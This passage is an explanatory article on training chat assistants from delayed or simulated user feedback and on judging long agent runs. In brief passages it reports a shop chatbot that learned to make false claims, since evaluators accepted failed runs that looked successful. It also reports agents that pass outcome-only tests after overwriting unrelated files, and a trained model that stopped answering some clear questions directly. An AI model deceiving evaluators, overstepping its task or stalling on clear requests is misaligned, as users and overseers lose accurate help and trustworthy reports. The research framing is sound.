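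Sharma and colleagues see two possible explanations. Short-term ratings may fail to reflect what users want in the long run, or people may have a lasting wish to let someone else decide. Researchers can't tell these explanations apart from ratings given at the time.

### Comparing finished conversations

One remedy is to ask for the preference later, when the conversation is over. Lang and colleagues' method works as follows:

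1. Collect pairs of finished conversations that start from the same prompt, and ask an evaluator which is better.
2. Train a preference model to predict the answers.
3. Let the current policy hold two new conversations from one prompt, and use the preference model to estimate how likely each is to be preferred.
4. Train a second model to estimate, at each turn, how likely the conversation is to win. Make replies more probable if they raise this estimate.

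The action value here is the chance that a conversation continuing from this reply would beat one the policy generates from the start. It therefore compares the reply with entirely different ways of running the conversation, as well as with other replies at the same point.

They tested this in a simulated lesson, where a teacher model explains a topic to a student model that prefers, say, discussions to lectures. A large language model, Gemini Ultra, compared lessons from their best method with lessons from a policy trained on single replies. It chose those from their best method more than 90 per cent of the time when the policies had 3 billion parameters, and 72 per cent of the time when they had 770 million.

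The policy trained on single replies had learned from an evaluator that considered each reply's effect on the whole lesson. Lang and colleagues also tried continuing the lesson from both replies and comparing the endings, but this worked no better. They suggest that such estimates go out of date as the policy changes. Fürnkranz and colleagues' loop avoids this by generating new rollouts in every round.

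### Trying out the next few turns

Wu and colleagues keep the score on the single reply but base it on simulated later turns:

1. Take the conversation so far and a candidate reply.
2. Let the model and a simulated user continue for up to w more turns, and repeat this several times.
3. Score each resulting conversation for task success and engagement, with a penalty for length.
4. Average the scores, and train the model to prefer replies with a higher average.

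With w = 0, only the immediate reply counts, and in the text file example the clarifying questions scored slightly higher than the finished code. With w = 2 or 3, they scored much higher, because the simulation included the correct program that followed. Wu and colleagues found that w = 2 balanced performance and computation well.

They also tested the trained model with 201 people, who each wrote a document with one of three assistants over at least eight turns and rated the interaction every three turns. Users of the trained model were 17.6 per cent more satisfied than users of the comparison models, and finished 10.4 per cent faster than users of the original model. Between turns 6 and 9, ratings of the original model fell while ratings of the trained model rose, so an early rating would have missed part of the difference.

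The training also made the model less likely to answer clear questions directly. On a separate set of questions, it asked for clarification on 53 per cent of the ambiguous ones, up from 16 per cent, but answered only 72 per cent of the clear ones directly, down from 90 per cent.

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, compare two replies through one continuation each. Their method, REFUEL, lets the current policy talk to a simulated user, returns to a randomly chosen turn, generates a different reply there and finishes the conversation again. A reward model scores both conversations as r and r′. The difference r − r′ is a noisy but unbiased estimate of the difference in Q between the two replies. The new policy should then satisfy

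(1/η) × [log(π_new(y) / π_old(y)) − log(π_new(y′) / π_old(y′))] = r − r′

where y and y′ are the two replies and η sets the size of the update. If both replies were equally likely before, η is 1 and the first conversation scores 0.5 higher, the new policy should choose the first reply about 62 times for every 38 times it chooses the second. Any amount that depends only on the conversation so far cancels out, so the learner doesn't have to estimate it.

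The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred each method's conversations to those of the original 8-billion-parameter model. REBEL is designed for single replies.

| Method | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Turn 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 70-billion-parameter model without this training | 70.4% | 61.0% | 55.4% |
| REBEL, last reply in recorded conversations | 51.6% | 45.4% | 42.2% |
| REBEL, last reply in the policy's own conversations | 55.2% | 54.2% | 57.8% |
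| REFUEL, after one round | 54.6% | 57.8% | 59.4% |

Much of the improvement at turn 5 came from training on conversations the policy had produced itself. When people use a policy trained on recordings, it has to continue from its own earlier replies, which may differ from those in its training data. Looking ahead added less, and with 500 test conversations, the last gap of 1.6 points could be due to chance.

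### When the simulated user is too helpful

In all four methods, a model supplies the consequences that the evaluator would otherwise have to foresee. If that model is unrealistic, its errors become part of the preference.

| Method | What supplies the foresight | What a poor simulation does |
|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | A world model that predicts the outcome of the user's decision | Rewards advice that works only in the predicted world |
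| Lang and colleagues | A simulated student who takes part in the whole lesson | Rewards teaching that suits only this student |
| Wu and colleagues | A simulated user for the next few turns | Overrates questions if the user always answers them well |
| Gao and colleagues | A simulated user for the rest of the conversation | Can reverse the order of two replies |

For example, suppose a direct answer helps half of all users. A clarifying question leads to a good result 90 per cent of the time if the user answers it properly, but only 20 per cent of the time if the user is annoyed and gives a vague reply. With a simulated user who always answers properly, asking succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If only 40 per cent of real users answer properly, asking has a success rate of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48, slightly below the direct answer's 0.5.

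To test how much the choice of simulated user matters, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of the same assistant with different simulated users and kept everything else the same. 283 people then compared the results. The assistant trained with a model prompted to play a user won 51 per cent of comparisons with the untrained assistant, which was no measurable gain. The assistant trained with a simulated user that had learned from real users' messages won 58 per cent.

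In automated tests, using a larger model to simulate the user helped when the model was trained on real messages, but not when it was only prompted to play the user. The choice of simulator mattered most in creative writing and made no clear difference in mathematics or coding. Suh and colleagues suggest that success in those subjects depends mainly on solving the problem and less on the exchange with the user.

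Wu and colleagues' participants did benefit from a model trained with a simulated user. That simulator was prompted to copy the style of earlier messages and show typical user behaviour. The participants were also all writing documents from a rough idea, where questions are especially likely to help. The two studies differ in too many other ways to show which of these factors mattered.

Other comparisons with real people suggest that language models prompted to act as users are too easy to please. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on customer service tasks. The simulators inflated agents' success rates and gave uniformly positive feedback, while people expressed dissatisfaction when something went wrong. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that agents' success rates varied by up to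 9 percentage points depending on which model played the user. Simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. They were least accurate as substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English.

Better simulators can narrow the gap between simulated and real users. In *SimulatorArena* (2025), which covered mathematics tutoring and document writing, ratings from simulated users based on real users' profiles correlated with human ratings at over 0.7, at 3 per cent of the cost. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that simulators trained for the purpose give more realistic feedback than prompted ones.

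### Judging an agent's work

The same question of what counts as one action arises when an agent operates a computer for hours. Its run may contain hundreds of clicks and commands, which together form a trajectory, but to the person who asked for a sales report, the whole run is a single action. A wrong figure in the report may go unnoticed until a meeting the following week.

Checking only the final result takes little effort, but it can miss how the agent got there. *OSWorld-Pro* (2026) points out that the usual tests of computer use work this way. An agent could pass such a test even after overwriting an unrelated file. *OSWorld-Pro* instead has a language model determine, for each step, which part of the task the agent is working on, whether that part is feasible at that point and whether the step makes progress. It uses a model because human evaluation of long runs is expensive.

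People agree fairly well on whether an agent's run succeeded. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students judged 931 runs of phone agents, using video, screenshots and the agents' stated reasoning. Two to four people judged each run, and two people judging the same run agreed 88.4 per cent of the time. Because about half the runs had succeeded, guessing would have produced about 50 per cent agreement.

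In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of evaluators agreed on 89 to 99 per cent of runs that involved several computer applications. For failed runs, evaluators also marked the step that caused the failure and the step where the agent first detected it. The two steps can be far apart. If an agent copies a price from the wrong column and the totals fail to match a hundred steps later, an evaluator who sees only the later step may blame the wrong action.

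Model evaluators can come close to human judgments of the overall result. For *iOSWorld* (2026), people checked a model's verdicts on 128 phone tasks and found substantial agreement. On individual criteria, the model was too lenient 79 times and too strict 69 times, so it had no strong bias in either direction.

Agreement is much lower on errors within an agent's run. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), two groups of reviewers looked for false or unsupported statements in the runs of industrial agents without seeing a model's assessment. One group agreed with the model in 65 per cent of cases and the other in 60 per cent. Agreement was moderate or better for factual and procedural errors but only slight for errors of logic and reference. The tasks also differ from those in the phone studies, which may explain part of the gap.

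How much of a run evaluators see also affects their judgments. In *Counsel* (2026), models judged each step using only the steps before it. People then checked the flagged errors with access to the full run. They skipped runs with no flagged errors because searching those would have taken too much work. This procedure can reveal false alarms, but it can't show how many errors the models missed in the skipped runs.

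Such misses affect training as well as testing. *AgentHorizon* (2026), which tests model evaluators on runs that narrowly fail, notes that rejecting successful runs removes useful examples from the training data and accepting failed runs adds bad ones. Failed runs that look successful are especially risky because, if evaluators often accept them, the agent learns to produce more of them, as the shop's chatbot did with its false claims.

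### When immediate ratings agree with later ones

Immediate ratings are practical to collect because users provide them for free, while an evaluator who waits for the outcome has to return to the case later or watch a simulation. A quick rating may also contain most of the information that a later one would. OpenAI still considers its users' ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

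Many conversations also end before consequences have much time to appear. Suh and colleagues limited their simulations to five turns, which covers 91 per cent of the real chats in their collection. If someone asks for the capital of Australia and gets the right answer, a later rating is unlikely to differ from an immediate one.

Liang and colleagues' human study gives the most direct measurement of whether immediate and later ratings agree. People who shopped with the chatbot trained with hindsight rated it 3.69 before the outcome and 3.71 afterwards, which was not a statistically significant difference, and their immediate ratings were correlated with true utility. With the chatbot trained on immediate comparisons, people's first ratings had no significant correlation with true utility. A developer who finds that immediate and later ratings agree therefore can't assume that they will still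 agree after training a model on the immediate ones. The study also took participants only about five minutes, so it didn't measure consequences that appear after weeks.
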